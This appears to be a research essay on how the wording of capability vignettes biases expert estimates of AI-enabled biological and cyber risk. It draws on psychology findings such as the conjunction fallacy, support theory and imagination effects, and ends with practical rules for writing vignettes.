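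Among the proposed causes, vividness has the weakest supporting evidence relative to how often people blame it. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vividness on judgement "is weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola, combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, which are small to medium effects.

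Those averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate its size, and where an experiment had several levels of vividness, they compared only the highest with the lowest. The experiments also measured outcomes such as whether people liked a product or meant to give up smoking, rather than probability estimates. In one experiment, a vivid recorded editorial persuaded people less than a plain one, perhaps because the details distracted them from the argument. In another pair of experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes more. A reviewer's feeling that a vignette is sensational is therefore poor evidence that it will distort the answers.

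There is much stronger evidence that explaining or imagining an outcome raises its judged probability, including the 23-point rise in the baseball experiment. In most of these experiments people made up their own explanations, whereas a vignette would supply one. A supplied explanation probably raises estimates too, since Tešić and Hahn report that research has consistently found people more confident in an event after they are given an explanation for it. Carroll's results suggest that a vignette could have this effect without spelling out an explanation, if it leads people to picture the outcome as having happened. Emotional detail may add to the effect when experts imagine the same scene repeatedly, as Szpunar and Schacter's students did.

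The effect of concreteness is harder to judge from these studies, because psychologists often treat it as part of vividness. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, with 377 students, replacing abstract words with concrete ones shifted attitudes by 0.33 standard deviations. But the concrete words in such experiments generally call up a picture, and a precise figure such as a 20% success rate is not easy to picture.

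Vague wording also causes problems. In Righetti's model, one reading of "non-experts" gave about four times the epidemic risk of the other. That difference is larger than most of the effects in this literature, so vignette writers should keep precise terms even if they make the condition a little easier to imagine.

### Which estimate the wording distorts

Under sequential conditioning, domain experts estimate P(H|C), the probability of harm given the capability. A vivid account of the capability should not change this estimate if it adds no information, because the experts must already treat the capability as certain.

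A vivid description may help an expert to assume the capability fully instead of half believing it. If it does, her answer will rise towards what she thinks the risk would be with that capability, so a higher answer under vivid wording is not always a distortion.

P(C) is more exposed, if the same people judge both. In the earlier example, P(C) was 0.4 and the total risk was 0.78%. Suppose that reading the vignette raises P(C) to 0.55, an invented figure. The total becomes

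0.55 × 1.5% + 0.45 × 0.3% = 0.96%,

although nobody has learned anything about AI. Asking separate groups prevents this. Where one panel has to do both jobs, its members can estimate P(C) before they see the vignette, which also guards against the effect that Koehler describes.

A vivid account of the attack can raise P(H|C) directly, and splitting the work between two groups doesn't prevent this. Suppose a story about an attack raises the virologist's estimate with the capability from 1.5% to 2.25%. If she reads the story only with the vignette, and her estimate without the capability stays at 0.3%, AI seems to multiply the risk by 7.5 instead of 5. If the story also raises the estimate without the capability by half, to 0.45%, the ratio is still 5, but the added risk grows from 1.2 percentage points to 1.8. Showing the same story before both questions therefore at best keeps the ratio unchanged,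 and can still inflate the added risk.

These experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a risk of around 1%. One way to estimate it is to use the change in odds from the baseball study, since adding the study's 23 percentage points to so small a risk would be absurd. Explaining an Expos win raised its judged odds from 0.85 to 2.19, or about 2.6 times, and the same multiple would turn 1.5% into 3.8%. That would be a serious distortion, but the calculation assumes that judgments about rare catastrophes shift as much as judgments about baseball.

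### The same condition, plain and vivid

An example about a town council shows the difference without describing an attack. Experts on local government have to estimate the probability that a council will miss its legal deadline on more than a quarter of planning applications next year. The plain condition is:

> In a trial, residents with no legal training had one hour to write an objection to a planning application. Among those with AI, 40% wrote an objection that the council had to answer in full, compared with 10% of those without AI.

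A vivid version has the same figures:

> Pat has never read a planning law. She sits at her kitchen table, still furious about the flats next door, and types one sentence into an AI system. Before her tea is cold, she has printed a six-page objection. In a trial, 40% of residents like Pat who used AI wrote an objection within an hour that the council had to answer in full, compared with 10% of those without AI.

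Both versions use the same concrete terms and leave out what happens to the council. But the vivid one is less neutral than it seems, because Pat's fury suggests that many residents want to object, and the experts are asked to estimate how many would want to. Vivid detail usually introduces a person's motives, as it does here.

Now suppose the author adds, "Pat's neighbours hear about it, hundreds of objections arrive, and by March the planning office is six weeks behind." This sentence contains little emotion, but it distorts the experts' estimates the most because it describes most of the steps that lead to the harm. An author who can make only one cut should remove this sentence rather than the detail about Pat's tea.

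### Imagining other outcomes

The baseball table also shows that explaining a second outcome can remove this effect. Participants who explained an Expos win and then a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of their choice gave about the same probability as those who had explained nothing. The second outcome has to be believable, but it does not have to be the opposite of the first. Explaining a win by the Marlins, whom nobody expected to do well, left the estimate at 64%.

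A researcher could therefore ask each expert, before estimating the harm, to explain how the capability could be available for all of 2028 without a major epidemic. The expert might write that few people wanted to attack, that attackers failed at a later stage, or that health officials contained the outbreak. These explanations are plausible, since even an expert who puts the risk at 1.5% thinks a year without an epidemic is 98.5% likely.

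The alternatives experts imagine must be outcomes in which the harm doesn't happen. Only one baseball team can win the division, so imagining the Cubs winning makes an Expos win seem less likely. But two ways of causing an epidemic can both occur, so an expert who imagines a second kind of attack has another reason to expect the harm. Listing the ways an event could happen usually raises its judged probability.

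Koriat and colleagues had much less success when they asked students to name two other replies to the first word before judging the reply on the page. These students' average estimate for related words was 69%, compared with 73% for students who had named no alternatives. The true figure was about 31%. Part of the reason may be that their students only named alternatives, while Hirt and Markman's wrote explanations of them. The two experiments also measured success differently. Hirt and Markman brought estimates back to those of people who had explained nothing, which may themselves have been too high, while Koriat and colleagues compared estimates with the truth. Imagining alternatives may undo the effect of a story without removing the inflation that comes from asking about one outcome.

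The order of explanations can also matter. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe a 1982 experiment in which a second, opposite explanation reduced the effect of the first but left people with some preference for the first. Explaining both possibilities before seeing any evidence worked about as well. *Scenario planning*, in which managers develop several futures side by side without favouring one, follows a similar idea. In their own experiments, on employee theft at a burger chain, Litchfield and Fan found, however, that people with several good explanations sometimes felt they needed less additional data. An expert who has written three good scenarios may likewise be less inclined to read the evidence.

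Leaving attack stories out of the capability condition is simpler and loses little, since the condition only has to describe the AI. Telling experts afterwards that a story was just an illustration probably won't undo its effect. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies that suggested a link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter, had some of them explain the link in writing, and then revealed that the cases were fictitious. Koriat and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explaining a theory helps belief in it persist. In a later study by Anderson, the added confidence from explaining remained a week later.

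Accounts of attacks are harder to remove from background reading, because real attacks are evidence that experts should know about. Organisers can balance them with cases where a capability existed and little happened. A history of WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, could also mention the lone hackers who had the same exploits and launched no destructive worms. Risk models raise a similar difficulty, because asking a specialist to estimate each step of an attack in turn is almost asking them to explain how it would succeed. If researchers also want a direct estimate of the overall risk, they should collect it first.

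### From students to specialists

None of these experiments used an AI scenario, and most participants were students with little at stake. Hirt and Markman's baseball volunteers were the closest to experts. Their estimates still rose by 23 points on average after they explained an Expos win, though those who scored higher on a test of baseball knowledge gave the Expos a lower probability (a correlation of −0.41). In the football experiment, students who knew more about the sport were also less influenced by what they had explained.

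Knowledge therefore seems to protect people from this effect to some extent, but the kind of knowledge may matter. Baseball fans see who wins each division every year, so they learn how often favourites fail. Specialists in engineered epidemics know far more biology than a student does, but they have no similar record of past attacks from which to learn how often one would succeed.

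## How added detail distorts probabilities

Adding a detail to an event can never make it more probable. Every year in which a novice with AI starts an epidemic is also a year in which someone starts one, so the first event can't be more probable than the second. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People still often judge the more detailed event to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

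### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each forecaster saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the statement about suspension alone to mean a suspension without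 an invasion.

The invasion gives the suspension a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think that people naturally ask how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both events happening. The higher figure doesn't seem to replace that estimate entirely. In a question about a health survey, students who made the same kind of error estimated on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students estimated that 59% of the men over 55 had had one.

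A cause seems to matter most when people would not have thought of it themselves. The forecasters in Istanbul also estimated the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, either alone (0.22%) or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). The gap was smaller than for Poland, perhaps because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices. Adding a motive can have the same effect. When students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a man previously convicted of smuggling, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the description of the killing included the words "to prevent him from talking to the police".

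The test in Istanbul shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which was wrong. The forecasters who read about the invasion may have overestimated its probability. Or those who read only about the suspension may have overlooked the most likely way for it to happen, in which case 0.14% was too low. This matters for capability vignettes because an added detail may lead one expert to overestimate the harm but remind another of a likely cause they had overlooked.

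Physicians committed the fallacy even when judging medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by probability. When a list included an untypical symptom both alone and combined with a typical one, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians who were asked how they had read the question, 60 had understood that a patient with one listed symptom might also have others.

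### The dispute over wording

The best-known test concerns an invented woman named Linda, who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, objected that researchers had ignored the difference between a single case and a relative frequency, and that because of this difference most such answers do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so in their view it does not apply to one woman's job.

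*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that people sensibly take "probable" in the Linda question to mean something like "plausible" or "credible". Listeners expect a speaker to tell them things that matter, but the description of Linda is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, since a bank teller is at least as probable as a feminist bank teller whatever Linda is like. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain to an imaginary foreigner what "probability" meant in the question. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 15 of the 18 students had preferred the feminist bank teller.

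The error nearly disappeared when the question asked about numbers of people. Students were asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement. None of 20 students in Munich gave a higher number for the narrower group, and only 3 of 23 in Salzburg did. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but asked for the "probability" that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 67% made the error. The word "probability" therefore seems to cause some of the errors.

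People also make this error when the question doesn't use the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One sequence was another with an extra green roll at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, whose mix of colours looked more like the die's.

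Kahneman and Hertwig later designed experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported them in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. He expected the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the error, while Kahneman expected the error to remain.

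| Average estimate, out of 100 | One other category on the page | No other category | Five other categories | Replication, no other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig was right only when the page showed no other category. Both men concluded that people make the error more readily when they have something to compare the description with. The last column shows results from Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, who repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They left out the other categories, which should have favoured Hertwig, but still found the error with both phrases. Tentori and Crupi also question a later version of the argument about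 "and" in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011).

The effect isn't universal, though. Mellers and colleagues also described James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans and artists. This description produced no error in their first experiment or in the replication, where people thought there were slightly fewer Republican artists than Republicans.

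The critics are probably right about part of the Linda result, but their explanation accounts for little of the Istanbul result. The forecasters there gave numerical probabilities for political events and had no character sketch to treat as relevant. They were also in a similar position to a domain expert, who usually reads one version of a vignette without seeing the plainer one. Counting cases works best when the same person judges both the broad group and the narrow one.

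### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. *Unpacking* means listing the ways an event could happen. It usually increases the support for the event, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes the ones they had considered more prominent.

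Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a human-caused epidemic" has a support of 1 and "no such epidemic" has 99, so the judged probability of an epidemic is 1%. Unpacking the first description into "a laboratory accident, an attack by one person, an attack by a group or state, or any other human-caused epidemic" might raise its support to 1.6. The judged probability would then be 1.6 / 100.6, or about 1.6%, although the event is the same. If a list of the ways a year could pass without an epidemic instead raised the support for "no such epidemic" from 99 to 150, the judged probability would fall to 1 / 151, or about 0.7%.

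Unpacking is easy to confuse with the conjunction fallacy, and in both cases the added detail often raises the probability estimate. Unpacking an epidemic into a list joined by "or" only describes the same event at greater length, so its probability should not change. An added condition such as "and the attacker used AI" should lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

Tversky and Koehler found that the problem is smaller when people judge frequencies. They also claim that it disappears when there are only two possibilities, so that people's probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found exceptions, with some pairs adding up to more than 100% and others to less.

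### Physicians, mechanics and political experts

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and explained that she had only one condition. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The other half were given a longer list, which also named three of the diagnoses covered by "none of the above". Those three and the remaining "none of the above" received a total of 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis, which both lists named, fell from 31% to 16% because the longer list named more alternatives to it.

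In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

- He would die during this stay: 14%.
- He would leave hospital but die within a year: 26%.
- He would live for between one and ten years: 55%.
- He would live for more than ten years: 69%.

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues instead asked medical students for the probability that he would survive his stay and the probability that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%.

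Under support theory, asking whether an epidemic will happen in 2028 should not in itself inflate the estimate, because the question has only two possible answers. But if researchers ask separately about epidemics caused by accidents, lone attackers, terrorist groups and states, each expert or group may overestimate the probability of the cause they are asked about, and the sum may be far too high.

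The effect can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever and a headache to 148 medical students and noted that many diagnoses were possible. When they named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when they also named four more serious conditions.

Leaving possibilities out can make a risk look too small. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the causes of a failure into branches, using a car that won't start as their example. Some people saw a full tree, while others saw one with several major branches missing. The second group should have assigned all the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. The same problem can affect a risk model with a branch labelled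 "other attacks", because experts may give that branch almost no probability.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock reported the opposite error in political experts. He asked specialists to judge how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede, and then to work through scenarios that led to those futures. Only one future in each set could come true, but after the exercise the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%. The experts most willing to consider many points of view, whom Tetlock calls foxes, were the most affected, presumably because they found each new story easier to believe. Open-mindedness usually improved his experts' forecasts, but a panel chosen for it might need more protection from this effect than a stubborn panel would.

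A sum greater than 1 reveals an error before anyone knows what will happen. That error also carries over into the risk estimate. In the earlier example, the probabilities of the three bands of trial results added up to 1, and the total risk was 0.48%. If a scenario exercise raised all three probabilities in proportion, to a total of 1.4, the calculated risk would be 0.67%. Dividing the answers by 1.4 would correct this only if the exercise had inflated each of them by the same proportion.

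Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Sloman and colleagues (2004) compared the effects of naming typical and atypical causes. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although the two mean the same thing. The atypical examples apparently drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. A biosecurity question that lists only exotic kinds of attack might likewise lower an expert's estimate of the total. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a related mistake, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two. Their results fit the idea that people average the two likelihoods, so that adding an unlikely possibility lowers the combined estimate.

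### When a detailed condition should give a higher answer

An expert who estimates more harm under a more detailed vignette has not necessarily committed the conjunction fallacy. The fallacy concerns the probability that several things all happen, but an expert answering a vignette question takes the described condition as given, and a condition with more requirements can be more dangerous. For example, few smokers are also exposed to asbestos, but those who are have a higher risk of lung cancer than smokers in general.

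Let C1 be a capability and C2 the open release of the model without safeguards, the default assumption in the worm survey. Suppose that

- the probability of the capability, P(C1), is 0.30;
- the probability of open release given the capability, P(C2|C1), is 0.20;
- the probability of harm is 10% if both are true, and 3% if the capability exists without open release.

Then the probability of harm given the capability alone is

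P(H|C1) = 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 3% = 4.4%.

The expert is right to answer 10% to the detailed vignette and 4.4% to the plain one. The contribution of futures with the capability to the total risk is

0.30 × 4.4% = 1.32%.

The mistake comes when AI specialists forecast only the capability while domain experts assume the open release as well. Someone who multiplies the two groups' answers gets

0.30 × 10% = 3.0%,

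which is more than twice the correct figure. Everyone on both panels may have answered perfectly. The calculation has simply treated every future with the capability as one with open release, when only a fifth of them are.

The conjunction rule does apply to the products. The probability that the capability arrives, the developer releases it openly and the harm follows is 0.30 × 0.20 × 10% = 0.6%. This is less than the 1.32% probability that the capability arrives and the harm follows under any kind of release. The other 0.72 percentage points come from cases where the capability arrives but the developer doesn't release it openly (0.30 × 0.80 × 3%).

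A mismatch can also make the risk look too small. If the vignette specifies closed weights and working safeguards, domain experts will answer 3%, and multiplying by 0.30 gives only 0.9%. The earlier vignette about a laboratory trial could cause the same mismatch, because it also specifies access, safeguards and dates. An AI specialist who forecasts only the trial result has forecast a more probable condition than the full vignette describes.

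Adding detail to a vignette makes the question clearer to the domain expert, but it also shrinks the share of futures to which her answer applies. If five details each have a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the full description covers about 3% of futures. Researchers then need estimates for much of the other 97% before they can estimate the total risk.

### Storylines and long chains

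Morgan and Keith made a similar complaint about climate research in 2008. Analysts had based projections of energy use and carbon emissions on a few detailed storylines about how the world might develop, usually without giving them probabilities. Morgan and Keith argued that detail makes a storyline seem more probable and makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. The result is too narrow a range of expected futures. This may be acceptable for planners who don't use scenarios as forecasts, but it is a problem for vignettes because the answers are used to calculate probabilities.

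Detail can make one story look too likely while making the outcome itself look too unlikely. A biologist absorbed in a vivid account of a lone attacker might overestimate the chance of that attack and forget about accidents. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Some catastrophes are of the second kind. If an epidemic could start in four independent ways, each with a 5% chance over some long period, the chance of at least one happening would be about 19%, even though each is improbable on its own.

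Splitting a story into steps and multiplying their probabilities can also understate the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success given the ones before. The whole attack then succeeds about 33% of the time. An expert wary of overstating the risk might write 70% for every step, which would seem reasonable to reviewers, but the overall estimate would fall to 17%, and at 60% per step it would be 8%.

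In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gives Trump less than a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, cites this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that when people break an event into many stages, they don't raise the odds of the later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones went well, and they overlook ways the event could happen without every stage. Trump's stages were plainly connected, because a candidate who had survived the early contests would have been much stronger than he looked in August, though one surprising victory can't prove that 2% was a bad estimate. The steps of a cyberattack are connected in a similar way, because an attacker who completes the early steps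 is more likely to be skilled, and so more likely to complete the later ones.

Chains don't always underestimate the probability of harm. Tversky and Kahneman report that people's direct estimates of combined events tend to exceed the product of their own estimates for the parts. A low product may therefore correct an inflated direct estimate. It may equally reflect overly cautious answers or routes to harm that the chain leaves out, and the product alone doesn't show which. The modeler has to check whether, at each step, the experts assumed that all the earlier steps had happened.

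### Rules for writing a vignette

Several practical rules follow from these findings:

- Give AI specialists and domain experts the same condition, word for word. If domain experts must assume open release, AI specialists must forecast it too. Otherwise researchers need the probability of open release and the harm both with it and without it.
- Include a detail only if it would change the domain expert's answer and an AI specialist could forecast it. Whether a model has open weights meets this test, but the name of the company probably does not.
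- If experts need a list of routes to the harm, keep it out of the condition, show it with the baseline question as well, include the most common routes, and say explicitly that others count.
- Describe the ways the harm could fail to happen in as much detail as the ways it could happen. Redelmeier and colleagues give physicians similar advice, which is to compare diagnoses at the same level of detail.
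- Where only one of several outcomes can happen, require the probabilities to add up to 100%. Where an expert estimates parts of a total risk, show her their combined probability beside her direct estimate and let her revise either.
- Use few steps, and repeat at each one that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Ask separately about routes that skip a step.
- Show the plain and the detailed condition to the same expert, and ask about numbers of cases where possible.

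In the open-release example, the researcher could begin with 1,000 possible futures. The capability arrives in 300 of them, and the developer releases the model openly in 60 of those. Harm follows in 6 of the 60 (10%) and in about 7 of the other 240, for a total of about 13 futures. An expert who sees these counts is unlikely to apply the 10% to all 300.

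## Judging the effects of capabilities nobody has seen

Imagining an event usually makes it seem more likely, but the effect can reverse when the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985, reprinted 2012), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness said to be spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others that it caused symptoms that are harder to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine the unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

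The students seem to have taken the difficulty of picturing the illness as a sign that it was improbable. A new AI capability may also be hard to picture, just as an inflamed liver is harder to picture than a headache. A virologist can easily picture a helpful colleague, but not an AI that outscores a team of virologists. Asking her to spend a minute imagining that AI might lower her estimate of the harm it would cause.

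The students in the experiment were asked about their own health and weren't told to assume the illness. A vignette tells the expert to assume the capability, so difficulty picturing it should mainly affect P(C). The expert's estimate of P(H|C) could still be lower if they can't picture what people would do with the capability.

### Forecasts of when the capabilities would arrive

Most experts in the 2025 biorisk survey expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

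Part of the error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the models with human teams only after the survey, so respondents had to guess how well the humans would do. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. A respondent who assumed that a good team would score 80% could have predicted AI's progress perfectly and still given a date years too late.

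In the worm survey, the median superforecaster expected the capability in 2029 and the median expert expected it in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, but they have not examined in depth Mythos's ability to write exploits, and they do not think their condition has been met. The worm forecast therefore only looks likely to be wrong, unlike the virology forecast, which plainly was. The condition describes what hackers achieve with the models they can get, so even 2031 could turn out right if strong safeguards hold until then.

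Forecasters have also overestimated AI. In the laboratory trial, they expected language models to help novices much more than the models did. Both kinds of error fit the experiment on imagined illness, because a beginner asking a chatbot for help at the bench is easier to picture than a benchmark score. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that test scores have risen faster than practical usefulness.

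### Why a wrong date does not refute the estimate of harm

A biologist who said "after 2030" and "1.5%" made two separate claims. The o3 result refuted the first, which was about when AI would reach the capability. The second is about what would happen once AI had the capability, and it could still be right even though she got the date wrong.

Suppose she had put P(C) at 0.1, with a risk of 1.5% given the capability and 0.3% without it. Her total risk was then

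0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%.

Learning that the capability exists raises P(C) to 1 and the total to 1.5%. The earlier total was too low by a factor of more than three, even though both of her estimates of harm were, by assumption, correct. Sequential conditioning is meant to contain this kind of mistake.

The two judgements can't be separated perfectly, however. An expert who treats the capability as news about AI progress needs some idea of how surprising the news is. In the earlier example, fast progress had a probability of 30%, and the capability arrived with probability 80% if progress was fast and 10% if it was not. That gave a risk of about 2.5%. Now suppose that the capability was easier to achieve than the expert thought, and had a 50% chance of arriving even without fast progress. Then

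P(fast|C) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35) ≈ 0.41

P(H|C) ≈ 0.41 × 3% + 0.59 × 1% ≈ 1.8%.

She understood epidemics perfectly, but her 2.5% was too high because she took the result as stronger evidence of fast progress than it was. If the experts in the biorisk survey found the virology score astonishing, their error about its date may have inflated their estimates of harm.

People who judge AI's abilities more accurately don't seem to estimate its harm very differently, though only one survey allows a comparison. In that survey, Parry and colleagues found that the most accurate fifth of respondents at predicting the laboratory trial's results put the outbreak risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents.

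### Answering for today's systems

An expert who only half believes the condition may answer 0.9% where she should answer 1.5%, as in the earlier example. A researcher who knew how much weight she had given the condition could calculate the 1.5%. But she probably doesn't know that she is partly answering a different question, let alone to what extent.

This is hard to detect in the written reasons that Murray and colleagues published beside each estimate from SaferAI's cybersecurity pilot. Nobody openly rejected the premise. A member of Group B came closest when considering a model that could solve the 244-minute puzzle. This expert admitted being unable to solve it in four hours, but added that "building LLM tools is still hard" and settled on 33%, only eight points above the baseline. Under the instructions, the criminals had access to the model and could use it in any way, including with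 extra software built around it. The word "still" suggests that the expert was thinking of the difficulties people had in early 2025, but the estimate could equally reflect a considered judgement that criminals would use even a brilliant model badly.

Reasoning from today's systems is sometimes correct. A member of Group A wrote that existing models could probably already solve the 7-minute puzzle, so any large benefit to attackers should be visible by now. This is a good argument about a capability people already have, but it can't work for one that nobody has yet. The same expert seems to have recognised this, because their estimate rose from 28% for the easiest puzzle to 75% for the hardest.

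An expert who gives the same answer at every capability level may not have ignored the vignette. In the later ransomware survey, some specialists argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. Murray and colleagues report that one participant cited LockBit, a criminal group that asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. An expert who thinks such barriers determine the number of attackers should give roughly the same estimate however capable the AI is.

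A researcher can check whether an expert has pictured the capability in a vignette by also asking her what the risk would be with the best model available today, and what the AI in the vignette could do that today's model can't. If she gives the same risk for both models and can't name any difference between them, she probably hasn't pictured the capability. Her answer should stand if she describes the difference accurately and explains why it wouldn't matter.

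### An adviser or a worker

An expert can accept that an AI has the described capability and still picture little more than a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. The specialists in the ransomware survey disagreed about how much a more capable model would help attackers move through a network after breaking in. Some argued that even a more capable model would probably not do more than skilled people already can. Others replied that the hardest puzzles take people hours of trial and error, so an AI that solves them could automate hours of an attacker's work.

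In the first argument, the AI is an adviser whose value depends on providing information the attacker lacks. In the second, it is a worker, which can be valuable even if it provides no new information, because it saves labour. Experts could reach either view while reading the benchmark correctly. But if the model can do the whole job unaided, an expert who thinks of it only as an adviser will miss the extra attacks that the saved time allows.

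The number of attempts raises the same issue. Specialists who expected an increase pointed out that finding flaws and writing attack code take up most of a group's time, and that AI could cut both drastically. Those who did not expect one questioned whether criminals would want to make so many more attacks, given the risk of attracting attention. These specialists understood the automation but disagreed about how criminals would behave, which is the kind of disagreement a vignette is supposed to expose. Murray and colleagues published the arguments only in summary, without each person's figures, so readers cannot tell how much either view changed the estimates.

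### Attacks that do not exist yet

Risk models usually begin with an attack that already happens and ask how much AI would increase it. This method fails when there are currently no attacks, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. In such cases, the expert has to estimate the number of attacks directly rather than adjust a past rate.

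The researchers can name the attack in that example, but their method can't cover wholly new kinds of AI-enabled attack, which they call "unknown unknowns". Asking experts to imagine some would help a little. One suggestion in the ransomware discussion was that stronger AI might lead to nastier extortion, such as threats to harm hospital patients, which could raise the highest ransoms. A panel that considered only past cases would not have thought of this.

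But a list of imagined attacks also has the problems of unpacking. A better use of the list is to decide which questions the risk model should include. If the panel can't describe an attack well enough to estimate it, the researchers should say that their total leaves it out rather than add a token 1% for "other".

### Beyond the hardest test

For the hardest puzzle in the pilot, members of Group A gave estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while both listed members of Group B gave 38%. Several people were unsure how to interpret the puzzles. A member of Group A called the previous puzzle "very impressive to me" but admitted not understanding every stage of it. Another suspected that they were overestimating the difficulty of the hardest puzzle because they were bad at Java, the language it used. Cybersecurity is a wide field, so experts who specialise in the harm being estimated may still be unfamiliar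 with the skills a puzzle tests.

These reactions would raise estimates, whereas the usual worry is that experts underrate capabilities they haven't seen. When experts can barely follow a task, the ability to do it may seem powerful to them, but they may also struggle to connect it to a real attack. Explaining the task better could therefore raise or lower their estimates.

A perfect benchmark score doesn't show how capable a model is, because a model that just manages the hardest task and one that could do tasks ten times harder both score 100%. Experts also have to estimate skills that the benchmark doesn't test. In the ransomware survey, they had to judge whether a model that excels at security puzzles would also help criminals get victims to pay. Participants observed that in earlier models all abilities tended to improve together, so a model that was good at programming was also good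 at negotiating. They thought this link had weakened with newer training methods that concentrate on technical problems. An expert whose understanding of AI comes from the older models might therefore infer too much about a new model's other abilities from its technical skill.

The human estimates of total risk spread further towards very high values as the assumed capability increased. Murray and colleagues consider this reasonable, since nobody had observed the highest level. Estimates from the language models they used as substitute experts were about as certain at the highest level as at the others, so the people seem to have judged their own uncertainty better.

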